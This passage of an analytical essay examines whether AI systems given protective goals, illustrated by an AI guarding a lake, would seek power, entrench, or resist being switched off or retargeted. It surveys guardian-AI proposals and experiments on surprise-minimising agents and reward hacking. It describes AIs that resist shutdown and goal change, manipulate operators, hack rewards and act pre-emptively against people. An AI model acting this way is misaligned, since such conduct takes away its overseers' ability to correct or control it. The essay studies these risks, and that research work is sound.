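People can supply the missing foresight. In a method that Farquhar and others published in 2025, an overseer approves or disapproves of each step based on how useful it looks for the future, and the AI doesn't learn from what eventually happens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this avoided reward hacking over several steps in language-model agents, including in a programming task. At the lake, the authority could approve work on the embankment and disapprove of buying the valley. The AI would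 do only as well as the authority's judgment allowed, and it would have a reason to make its proposals look good.

An AI's goal can extend past the deadline for its work. If the AI is told to spend one year making the lake safe for the next 50, it stops working after a year, but its score depends on all 50. This could be worse than an ordinary 50-year goal, because the AI can't correct anything after it stops and so has reason to put lasting controls in place first. For example, it might lock the towns' sluices permanently or leave behind a program to guard them.

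Goldstein and Robinson think goals with a fixed date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, but not if the AI is unsure of the current date. An AI that had to keep the lake full until the end of December might go on guarding it in January in case its clock was wrong. Training might also give the AI a longer goal than its designers intended, since in a one-year test an AI would behave much the same whether its goal was to keep the lake full for a year or forever.

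### Targets with an upper limit

A *homeostatic* goal penalises both too much and too little of something, much as the body regulates its temperature. "Keep the lake at today's level" is already such a goal. The penalty often grows with the square of the deviation, so it might be 1 point for being 1 cm off, 100 points for 10 cm, and 40,000 points if a dam lowers the lake by two metres.

An AI with this penalty gains very little from correcting the last centimetre, so small disturbances give it only a weak reason to acquire better equipment, but the dam still gives it a strong one. The upper limit also applies only to the water, so it doesn't restrict the AI's power over the valley.

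Designers could add a target for the AI's own resources, such as owning two hectares of land. If buying the plot in the valley brought its total to 30 hectares, the AI would incur a penalty of 28², or 784 points. It would still buy the plot, because cutting the chance of a dam from 40% to 5% would reduce its expected penalty by 14,000 points. The new target would also give it a reason to defend its two hectares if the authority tried to take them back. A penalty that applied only to owning more than two hectares would not give it that reason.

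Recent experiments show that a limited reward doesn't always keep an AI on its task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small simulated world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned a reward for reducing three "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. After subtracting any later growth in these needs, an agent can't relieve more need than it starts with, so this second reward could never total more than 0.75 in an episode.

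Some agents could also use an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, the results were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The reward didn't favour this behaviour. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and then finished the task, earning at least 1.46 in total on every layout tested, but the agents earned about 0.7. They kept their needs low, acted almost at random and never learned to finish. A penalty of 0.01 per reset restored task completion in only 3 of 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.1 restored it in all 20, although Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small.

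These agents had no power to acquire and nobody to defend the reset button against. The result is evidence about a different weakness of bounded goals. A learning system may settle for a signal that its goal has been met, whether or not it has. At the lake, an AI might do this by making its gauge show today's level whatever the water did. It is encouraging that a modest penalty worked, but the authority would have to know about the loophole to penalize its use.

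### An AI with no use for the outside world

Some researchers have tried to design an AI for which outside power would be useless, not just less useful. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

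The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when its rewards for the episode are already fixed. Taking over the outside world therefore could not increase those rewards. The agent might still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, where the operator gives out the rewards.

The agent must also believe that the outside world can't affect its reward, which is harder to ensure. It might suspect that its reward is really a number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a plan in the outside world to change that number.

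Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks outside events. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably settle on harmless models eventually and keep to them. It will also eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

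The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that accurate but dangerous models need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The first assumption makes the agent far too demanding to build. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before then. They consider whether it might blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the room, but reply that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

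This agent could advise the water authority but couldn't look after the lake. It could design an embankment and earn a reward for convincing the operator that the design was good. It would have no reason to care whether the lake was still there in 50 years, so it wouldn't seek power to protect it.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make the AI useful by blocking its shutdown until it has done its work. For example, the authority could lock the shutdown code in a safe and release it after a year if the lake was still at today's level.

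Shutdown is an easy goal to reach, so a powerful AI wouldn't need to gather resources indefinitely. Unlike an AI that makes paperclips, one that has shut down can't keep working to make sure it succeeded. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since it would have to be running to believe anything.

The goal also works as a tripwire. If the AI learned to break into secure systems, it would use that ability to open the safe and switch itself off. The authority would lose its guardian but find out about the new ability without suffering an attack.

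While the safe stays locked, however, the AI wants to keep the lake at today's level because that is how it gets the code. It still has a reason to buy the valley if doing so improves its chance of getting the code. The design relies on shutdown being easier to obtain than control of the valley for any AI capable of either.

A more common objection is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by flooding farms until the authority did so. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could learn from such failures and start again with a better environment. They also suggest shutting the AI down slowly if it misbehaves, which would delay its goal while leaving it too little computing power to cause further trouble. This works only for failures that people can recover from, which would exclude some floods.

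The AI might also build helpers that don't want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to make its helpers safe, because it would have the same worries about unpredictable helpers as people do. But the AI only needs them to be safe until it gets the code, because what they do afterwards doesn't affect its goal.

An AI that wants to be shut down may also want to protect its shutdown. If it wanted only a temporary shutdown, it might set up defences first so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. If it wanted to stay off forever, it might try to stop anyone from switching it back on. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an AI that builds a helper to turn all the matter in the universe into protection against being switched back on. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a shut-down AI can't entrench, but it could build the helper before it shuts down.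 To avoid the problem, the AI would have to want only to stop now, without caring whether it stayed off.

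## What would an AI need in order to protect a domain from everyone else?

An AI that protects something has reason to gain power over other people only if they can affect what it protects. In the extreme case, the universe has two halves that can't affect each other. People live in one half and an AI runs the other. The people choose the AI's goal at the start, and after that no object or message can cross between the halves. The AI's total utility is

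U = U(AI's half) + U(people's half)

and nothing the AI does can change the second term. As long as it judges its acts by what they cause, it has no reason to seek power over the people, even if they chose its goal badly. It might make a mess of its own half, but theirs would be safe from it.

If the lake is instead in the AI's half, the AI may still need pumps and embankments against storms, but it has nobody to police. If someone opens a single road between the halves, the AI has a reason to guard or block the road. It has a reason to control the people at the other end only if it can reach them and guarding the road isn't enough.

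People in an ordinary valley can affect a lake by damming the river, pumping out groundwater, spilling chemicals or lobbying for a new water law, and new technologies may add more ways. An AI that can't guard against all of these has more reason to control the people who might try them. Several proposals for guardian AIs, which would protect people from one another and otherwise leave them alone, start from this problem.

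### A guardian on every spacecraft

In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), the research organisation Forethought considers what might happen if people sent probes to settle other stars and let each colony govern itself. It describes how a rogue colony could waste vast resources in a race to claim new territory, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroy the universe. Destroying the universe might be possible through *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately.

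Punishment would come too late to prevent any of this, since the nearest galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an offence and respond. Forethought therefore proposes putting a guardian in every colony:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. People might have to delay the first departures until they have settled its rules.
2. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means that nobody there could overpower it. It may have to monitor the growth of industry and check that any new superintelligence is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it.
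3. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits how the colonists use computing power and other resources, and stops forbidden activities.
4. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board, and it stops probes that break the rules against wasteful racing.
5. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote or when someone discovers another way to destroy the universe.

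It might also enforce contracts between distant colonies and collect taxes for public goods. In everything else the colonists would govern themselves.

The nightwatchman forbids very little, but it has to be the strongest party in every inhabited star system, partly because there could be so many colonies. Suppose there are 10¹⁵, a million in each of a billion galaxies, and each colony's nightwatchman has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of ever letting someone destroy the universe. The expected number of failures is then one, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, each nightwatchman's chance of failure has to be about one in 10¹⁷. Preventing less serious offences doesn't require such reliability. Forethought points out that if a few people avoid their galactic taxes, "that is not the end of the universe".

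The nightwatchman also has to arrive first, because one sent after a rogue colony might never catch up with it, or might find it too strong to stop. It therefore needs its power before anyone has done anything wrong. Forethought accepts that slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, could leave without a nightwatchman.

Forethought worries that founding such a system could lock in bad rules. If the rules forbid too much and are hard to change, they may end moral and social progress. Forethought also expects rogue colonies to find ways around rules that forbid too little, or to rewrite rules that are easy to change.

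If all the nightwatchmen are identical, one bug could affect every colony at once. Using different designs makes that less likely, but raises the chance that at least one design is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that lets colonies go rogue. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman has the fault. With a hundred independent designs, there is practically no chance that all of them have it, but a 63% chance that at least one does, and one rogue colony may be enough to destroy everything.

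Forethought also accepts that the surveillance would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. The nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site, though perhaps not every individual. Forethought says nobody should trust any government with this power today, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. The proposal depends on building AI systems that provably do only a precisely defined job. Forethought would "probably oppose" the nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow rules.

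The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. As the universe expands, galaxies will drift too far apart to affect one another, as in the universe with two halves, so a disaster in one could never reach another. A guardian that also has to prevent suffering would have to stay on, because suffering matters even where it can't spread.

### Guardians for Earth

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would guard this planet. It would prevent wars of invasion, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that aren't aligned with it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the ASI would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

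Bostrom and Omohundro expected AIs to protect themselves and gather resources as a means to other goals. In Neyman's proposal, designers would write some of these instrumental goals into the guardian's duties. The guardian would resist being shut down or altered, except through a procedure everyone had agreed on in advance. It would improve itself so that other AIs could safely become more capable too, and it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. Neyman hopes that the United States and China would agree to build it together, and that a consensus of the major powers could later amend its duties or retire it.

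A reader of Neyman's proposal raised a difficulty with a guardian that bans war. States now negotiate knowing that war is a last resort, so whatever replaced war in that role would matter a great deal. The founders might have to settle very contentious questions, such as who may claim which parts of space, before anyone would agree to the guardian.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed a guardian with a time limit. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance systems and a huge number of robots. The AI would help abolish disease and scarcity, and would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would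 oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI. The arrangement is meant to give people time to work out how to create advanced AI safely. A later article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel 2012), considers both temporary and permanent nannies.

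The time limit does not reduce the AI Nanny's power before it expires, and it may conflict with the Nanny's other duties. A more intelligent AI is the kind of technology that could threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its goals, so the Nanny would have a reason to prevent its own successor from being built. Designers would have to make the handover outweigh that reason, or exempt the successor from the ban on threatening technologies.

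Omohundro's argument raises the worry that the Nanny would seek power. Goertzel replies that the argument mainly concerns AIs competing with others of similar strength. The Nanny would be stronger than anyone else, with the goal of staying so for 200 years. But this only means that people would give the Nanny at the start the power it would otherwise have reason to seek. Omohundro's argument can also apply without a rival. The chess-playing robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it is the only AI in the world.

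*Nanny AI*, a short encyclopaedia-style entry, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making such an AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be easier to make safe, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while radically redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but people would still have to specify what the Nanny may do with its control of the world. Goertzel also admits that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who say it has misinterpreted them.

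### Opponents who can plan

A saboteur, unlike a flood, might look for the weakest point in an embankment. Suppose the lake's embankment could give way in ten places, and the AI can watch five of them. If a flood is equally likely to strike any of the ten, the AI will be watching the right place half the time. But a saboteur who knows which five places the AI watches will always choose one of the other five. The AI can get back to one half by choosing its five places at random every night and telling nobody. Against an intelligent opponent, it therefore has a reason for secrecy as well as a reason to watch all ten places.

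Unlike a drought, people can also respond to monitoring by hiding what they are doing. If the towns learn that the AI reads their correspondence, they may start planning the dam in person, and the AI will need more intrusive surveillance to know as much as it did before.

Other AIs would be even harder to monitor, because a guardian may not understand what a more capable AI is trying to do, even if it can see every step. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, discusses this problem. The guardian might therefore have to keep its own technology ahead of everyone else's, possibly by banning all better AI. The power it needs would then depend on how powerful others are. If the towns acquire a stronger AI, the lake's guardian needs more power, even though the lake hasn't changed.

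But people can make promises, accept compensation or change their minds, and the weather can't.

### The case for acting first

If an opponent is getting stronger, an AI may have more to lose by waiting. Suppose the AI at the lake could deprive the towns of any means of building a dam, now or later. If it tries today, it has a 90% chance of success, but if it fails, the towns will retaliate and drain the lake. If it waits, there is a probability *q* that the towns will one day try to lower the lake, and by then they will have a 60% chance of succeeding. The lake's chance of survival is

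0.9 if the AI acts now, and 1 − 0.6*q* if it waits.

Acting now is better whenever *q* is above one in six. So an AI that cared only about the lake would act against towns even if it thought there was a 75% chance that they would never threaten the lake.

The towns can reason the same way about the AI. Political scientists call the resulting problem the *security dilemma*, which arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978) analysed it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that even states that want only security can end up in an arms race or a war.

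Preservation goals don't prevent this. Suppose one AI guards the lake and another guards the towns' reservoir. Each wants only to keep what it has, but pumps that can refill the lake can also drain the reservoir, and the other AI's pumps can drain the lake. Each AI needs ten pumps for bad weather, plus *a* pumps for every pump that the other AI owns. If *a* is below 1, both will be satisfied when each has

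x = 10 / (1 − a)

pumps. If defence is easy and *a* is 0.5, they stop at 20 pumps each. If *a* is 0.9, they stop at 100. If *a* is 1 or more, no number of pumps satisfies both, and each AI keeps buying for as long as it can.

In Jervis's analysis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive from offensive equipment. A weir can help defend a lake but can't drain a reservoir, so an AI that builds one threatens nobody. Pumps could be used for either purpose, so others can't tell from the pumps alone whether the AI is a threat.

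### The case against acting first

When defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a guardian can protect its domain without being stronger than everyone else. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states fare best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter attacks. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and later rises again.

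Forethought accepts that star systems could govern themselves without much fear of conquest if defence had the advantage in space. Its case for nightwatchmen relies on harms that even a well-defended star system couldn't stop, such as vacuum decay. If defence had the advantage, an AI trying to protect one star system from invasion would have little reason to police the others. An AI trying to prevent suffering everywhere would still have a reason, because its domain includes the places where other people live.

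But a defensive advantage doesn't remove all suspicion. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that it encourages even states with aggressive plans to adopt defensive equipment, so a state that wants to prove its good intentions has to make large concessions. Similarly, others can't tell from a weir whether the AI behind it would drain the reservoir if it could. Showing good intentions might be easier for AIs than for states, since developers could let others inspect how they trained the system. Neyman's plan depends on such inspections.

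Parties that distrust one another can also make an agreement if they can enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent their compromise and give those systems the military means to uphold it. At the lake, the authority and the towns could put the sluices under a jointly designed AI that releases a fixed amount of water. Neither side would then need more pumps to protect itself from the other, but this AI would need enough power to resist both. Neyman also considers weaker arrangements, including conventional treaties, a guardian that relies on diplomacy, and separate American and Chinese guardians that oversee each other.

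Acting first can also increase the threat it was meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the towns will try to lower the lake, and a 60% chance that they will succeed if they try. The risk to the lake is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The AI could buy up the valley and halve the towns' chance of success to 30%, but this would anger them enough to raise the chance of an attempt to 40%. The risk would then be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, so the AI would have doubled the risk by gaining power.

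This gives a moderately strong guardian more reason for restraint than an overwhelming one. If the AI could push the towns' chance of success below 15%, the risk would fall below the original 6%, however angry they were. That may be one reason Forethought and Neyman propose guardians that nobody could defeat. But a guardian that has to gain strength gradually would pass through a stage at which it provokes more danger than it prevents, and others would have good reason to stop it then. Neyman's guardian avoids this only if the major powers agree to create it.

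### Keeping the guardian and its goal in place

A guardian that has dealt with every outside threat could still fail if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. Suppose the lake has a 0.5% yearly risk of ruin with the AI in charge and 2% without it. The lake's chance of surviving 50 years is 78% if the AI stays in charge throughout, but 42% if the authority gives the AI a different job after ten years. The AI therefore has a reason to resist the change. Paperclips that an AI had already made would survive such a change, but a lake it had protected for years could still be ruined once the protection stopped.

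*Goal preservation* appears on most lists of instrumental goals, including the one Tarsney discusses. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument. If an AI cares only about maximising its utility function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an act would alter that function, it will never choose that act, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

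*The Veto Variable* (2026) claims more broadly that people are a liability for securing any goal. This is too strong for a guardian that makes mistakes. If the AI's gauges fail and it starts draining the lake, an engineer who can override it may save the lake. The AI has reason to keep that engineer as long as the engineer is more likely to correct its errors than to turn it against its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation that Thorstad makes about power: an AI may have several goals to balance. An AI that valued obeying the water authority as well as the lake might let the authority switch it off.

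Southan, Ward and Semler raised a more fundamental objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Suppose the AI drops its goal of protecting the lake on Monday night and lets the lake drain on Tuesday. On Monday it had the goal, but the lake was still full. By Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. Southan and colleagues conclude that the AI was not irrational at any time.

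The obvious reply is that the AI made its mistake on Monday, when it still wanted the lake to be full and could foresee what would happen. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because keeping her goal is a necessary means to a blue wall.

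Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up the means that one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, the agent no longer has it. The critic responds that an agent is irrational if it does not take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails.

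The disagreement is easier to see in terms of how the AI scores the future. Other participants in the discussion contrast two things that an AI might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] and E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is the score that state gets under the AI's present goal, and Vₜ is the score it gets under the AI's goal at time *t*. An AI that maximises the first sum has a reason to protect its goal, because a drained lake scores badly under its present goal even if that goal later changes. If it maximises the second sum instead, it has a reason to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. For example, it could adopt the goal of leaving the lake at whatever level it reaches, and get a perfect score forever.

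One of the paper's three authors replied that their argument doesn't assume either formula and isn't a prediction of what AIs will do. Its conclusion is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to abandon its goal. The author also agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AIs might preserve their goals for other reasons.

This gives little reassurance about the AI at the lake. Its utility function depends only on the lake's level in ten years, not on what the AI will want by then. An AI that maximises that function today is of the first kind. The timing problem matters more for an AI that has goals in some looser sense, and designers might prefer such an AI if they knew how to build it. One participant in the discussion thought nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal description of an AI indifferent to changes in its goals.

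### How long could a guardian last?

A dictatorship can become unstable when the dictator dies, supporters change sides, or a successor wants different things. Finnveden and colleagues argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove these causes. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

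The institution would first have to keep an exact record of its goal. It could store whole AI minds that understood the goal in detail, use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data, and keep copies in many places. To stop its working AIs from drifting from the goal, it could regularly reset them to a tested version, have less exposed copies supervise them, and settle disputes by majority vote. If an idea kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could forbid research into it. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

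Natural disasters would threaten an AI civilisation less than they threaten people. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be only 37%. But the main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight for several years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

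In discussing human opponents, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AIs to outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person. They noted that renting computing hardware roughly comparable to a human brain would cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices, and expected it to get much cheaper. They doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, because it would probably be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

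Forethought's nightwatchman has to control almost the same things. An institution would need this control whether it wanted to preserve democracy or reverence for a particular religion. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, preserving any feature of society against all opposition takes similar kinds of power, whether the feature is good or bad.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Over longer periods, they think the most likely cause of failure is a powerful alien civilisation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure that AIs would never drift from their goals, since they know of no argument that rules out every possible cause of drift.

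This conclusion applies less to a weaker guardian, such as an AI that runs a lake, because it depends on the assumption of dominance. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become permanent in stages. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. This is a particular danger with a temporary guardian like the AI Nanny, which would have 200 years to make itself harder to remove.

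A guardian could also resist every change to itself except those made in approved ways, such as by a democratic vote. It would then have no reason to resist a change that people had properly voted for, but it would also protect the voting procedure. That would give it reason to look for bribery, forged votes and propaganda, and it would often have to judge for itself whether a vote to switch it off was genuine.

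## How have trained systems with stabilising or protective goals behaved?

Nobody has built an AI with protective goals that is powerful enough to test these arguments directly. But researchers have trained small agents to keep their surroundings stable, and have tested how language models behave when something they might protect is threatened.

The gridworld agents that took a person's sushi or disabled an off-switch had a separate task and a penalty that shaped how they did it. For some earlier agents, keeping things familiar was the only task.

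### Rewarding an agent for the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to find the world as they were used to finding it. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". During an episode, the agent keeps a running estimate, *p*, of how likely it is to meet each state. Its reward at step *t* is

r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

The agent estimates pₜ₋₁ from the states before step *t*, so a new state earns more reward the more it resembles them. The agent then updates the estimate with the new state. Collecting more of this reward lowers an upper bound on the total entropy of the states the agent visits.

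Suppose the AI at the lake had this reward and fitted a bell curve with standard deviation σ to past water levels. A level 10 cm from the average would earn it 10²/(2σ²) points less than the average level. That loss is 0.125 points if σ is 20 cm and 12.5 points if σ is 2 cm, so the AI loses more from a disturbance of the same size when the lake has been steadier.

The AI's sense of what is normal would also change over time. If the dam kept the lake two metres lower for long enough, the low level would become familiar, and the AI would have a reason to stop people from refilling the lake. This reward therefore works like a goal of preserving whatever the agent is used to.

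In a quiet world, an agent can earn the reward by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues studied *unstable* settings, where surprising things keep happening unless the agent prevents them. They measured instability by comparing agents with one that acted at random. The table gives the difference in entropy for three games.

| Game | Agent that seeks novelty | Agent that minimises surprise |
|---|---|---|
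| DefendTheLine, in which monsters attack | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In DefendTheLine, acting at random produces about as much disorder as deliberately seeking it, and an agent has to work to reduce it. But in Berzerk, little happens unless the agent seeks it out, so an agent whose goal is to keep things calm has little to do.

In the unstable settings, the agents learned useful behaviour without any reward from the games. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent kept clearing rows and never let the blocks reach the top. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, and another stayed on its pedestal while random forces pushed it and objects flew at it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both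 the cliff and the pedestal.

The agents also accepted disturbance early to get stability later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. The trained agent accepted more surprise at first while it searched for a door, but it learned this strategy only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

Researchers could also choose what the agent treated as normal. When they filled its memory with a picture of a Tetris board, such as one with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. An agent that prefers a familiar state may therefore try to create it where it doesn't yet exist.

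### Freezing, watching and hiding

The SMiRL agents could mostly see everything that mattered. An agent with a narrower view can reduce surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), a team that overlapped with SMiRL's, wanted agents that would instead bring the unseen parts of the world under control. Such an agent often has to look before it can stabilise anything, as with the valve whose position the AI couldn't see.

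Their agents learned a model of the world that kept track of objects out of view. The model gave the agent a *belief* at each moment, a probability for every possible state. Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish being sure of the present state from having the same belief throughout an episode. Suppose a box can be in any of four places, and each is equally likely when the agent can't see it. With these invented figures, the entropies in bits are:

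| Situation | Belief at each moment | Average belief over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The box moves out of sight | 2 | 2 |
| The box moves while the agent watches | 0 | 2 |
| The agent has found and frozen the box | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose only goal is to be certain where a moving box is at each moment can just watch it, but if the goal is for its average belief over time to have low entropy, it has a reason to stop the box. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that searches for a goat and then builds a fence around it.

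Their main reward, IC2, was a variation on this idea:

reward = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄ₜ)

Here qₜ is the agent's present belief and q̄ₜ is its average belief so far in the episode. KL measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they match. The formula also gives higher scores to uncertain beliefs, to encourage exploration. In the example, a box the agent never looks at therefore scores as highly as a frozen one. Only experiments could show which the agents would prefer.

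Rhinehart and colleagues used three kinds of simulated world:

- **TwoRoom** has an empty room and a busy one, where coloured particles move about. The agent can tag a particle, which stops it permanently. In the larger version there are five particles on a 15-by-15 grid, and the agent sees a 5-by-5 area. Episodes last 100 steps.
- **DefendTheCenter**, based on Doom, puts the agent in the middle of a round arena while monsters approach. It can turn left, turn right or shoot, for 500 steps.
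- **OneRoomCapture3D** contains a bouncing box, which the agent can freeze or pin against a wall. Episodes last 150 steps.

They trained each method from three random starting points and ran each trained agent 50 times, for 150 runs per method. They measured how often the moving objects were in view and how many the agent froze, trapped or shot. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, they also measured the entropy of the objects' true positions.

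The IC2 agents sought out the particles and froze them. They also approached the box and froze it, and in the arena they usually kept turning in one direction and reliably shot the monsters. They did all this without any external reward. In several of the worlds, they performed nearly as well as agents with privileged access to the world's true state or the game's score.

By contrast, an agent rewarded only for gaining information found the moving objects and kept them in view, but generally left them alone. In the arena, it turned until a nearby monster came into sight, then kept the monster centred in its view. Monsters move unpredictably, so there was always more to learn by watching one.

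The SMiRL agent treated what it could see as the whole state of the world. It often stayed in the empty room while the particles kept moving next door, where it seldom saw them and had little control over them. In the lake example, this would be like an AI turning off its gauges.

A fourth agent was rewarded for both stability and information. It trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement gave the agent extra information.

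These results show that an agent can learn to take control of other things purely because they move. But the agents had a free and permanent way to stop those things, and they could not choose to do nothing. The experiments don't show whether an agent would first gather resources or build tools to make its surroundings predictable. Each method was also trained only three times, and the combined agent's results varied more between runs.

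Rhinehart and colleagues warned against using such agents carelessly. If several robots had this kind of reward, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about what they would do. Among living things, an agent might learn to "trap or destroy them", unless it expected cooperation to make the future more predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it agrees with the earlier result that a regulator has reason to make other people predictable.

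In a later paper, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put agents in a field of randomly moving butterflies and in a maze where nothing moved. The agent that minimised surprise interfered with the butterflies, catching them because a caught butterfly can't fly anywhere unexpected. In the maze it stood still. An agent that maximised surprise avoided the butterflies and explored the maze.

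They also built an agent that could switch between the two aims from one episode to the next. It learned which to choose from

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode and H_random is the entropy that random behaviour produces. The agent therefore came to prefer whichever aim let it make the bigger difference. In the maze it chose to seek surprise. In a large field it chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. In a small field, even random movement caught most of them, so reducing surprise further made no more difference than raising it, and the agent settled on avoiding the butterflies.

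An agent that only minimises surprise doesn't have this choice. Its behaviour depends on whether the world changes by itself and whether the agent can stop the change. Similarly, an AI guarding a steady lake may have nothing to do.

### Language models with something to protect

A language model gets its goal in words, on top of whatever values it acquired in training, so it may refuse to protect something by harmful means. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) measured how Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba, weighed its assigned goal against those values.

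The experiment paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts, giving 252 conflicts. In each, the model could commit the harm and save its goal, or refuse and lose the goal. Several goals were protective, such as keeping a regional hospital from closing permanently, keeping an organisation from abandoning its mission, preventing a hundred deaths, avoiding replacement by a successor, and preserving the model's own harmlessness from retraining. The harms ranged from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

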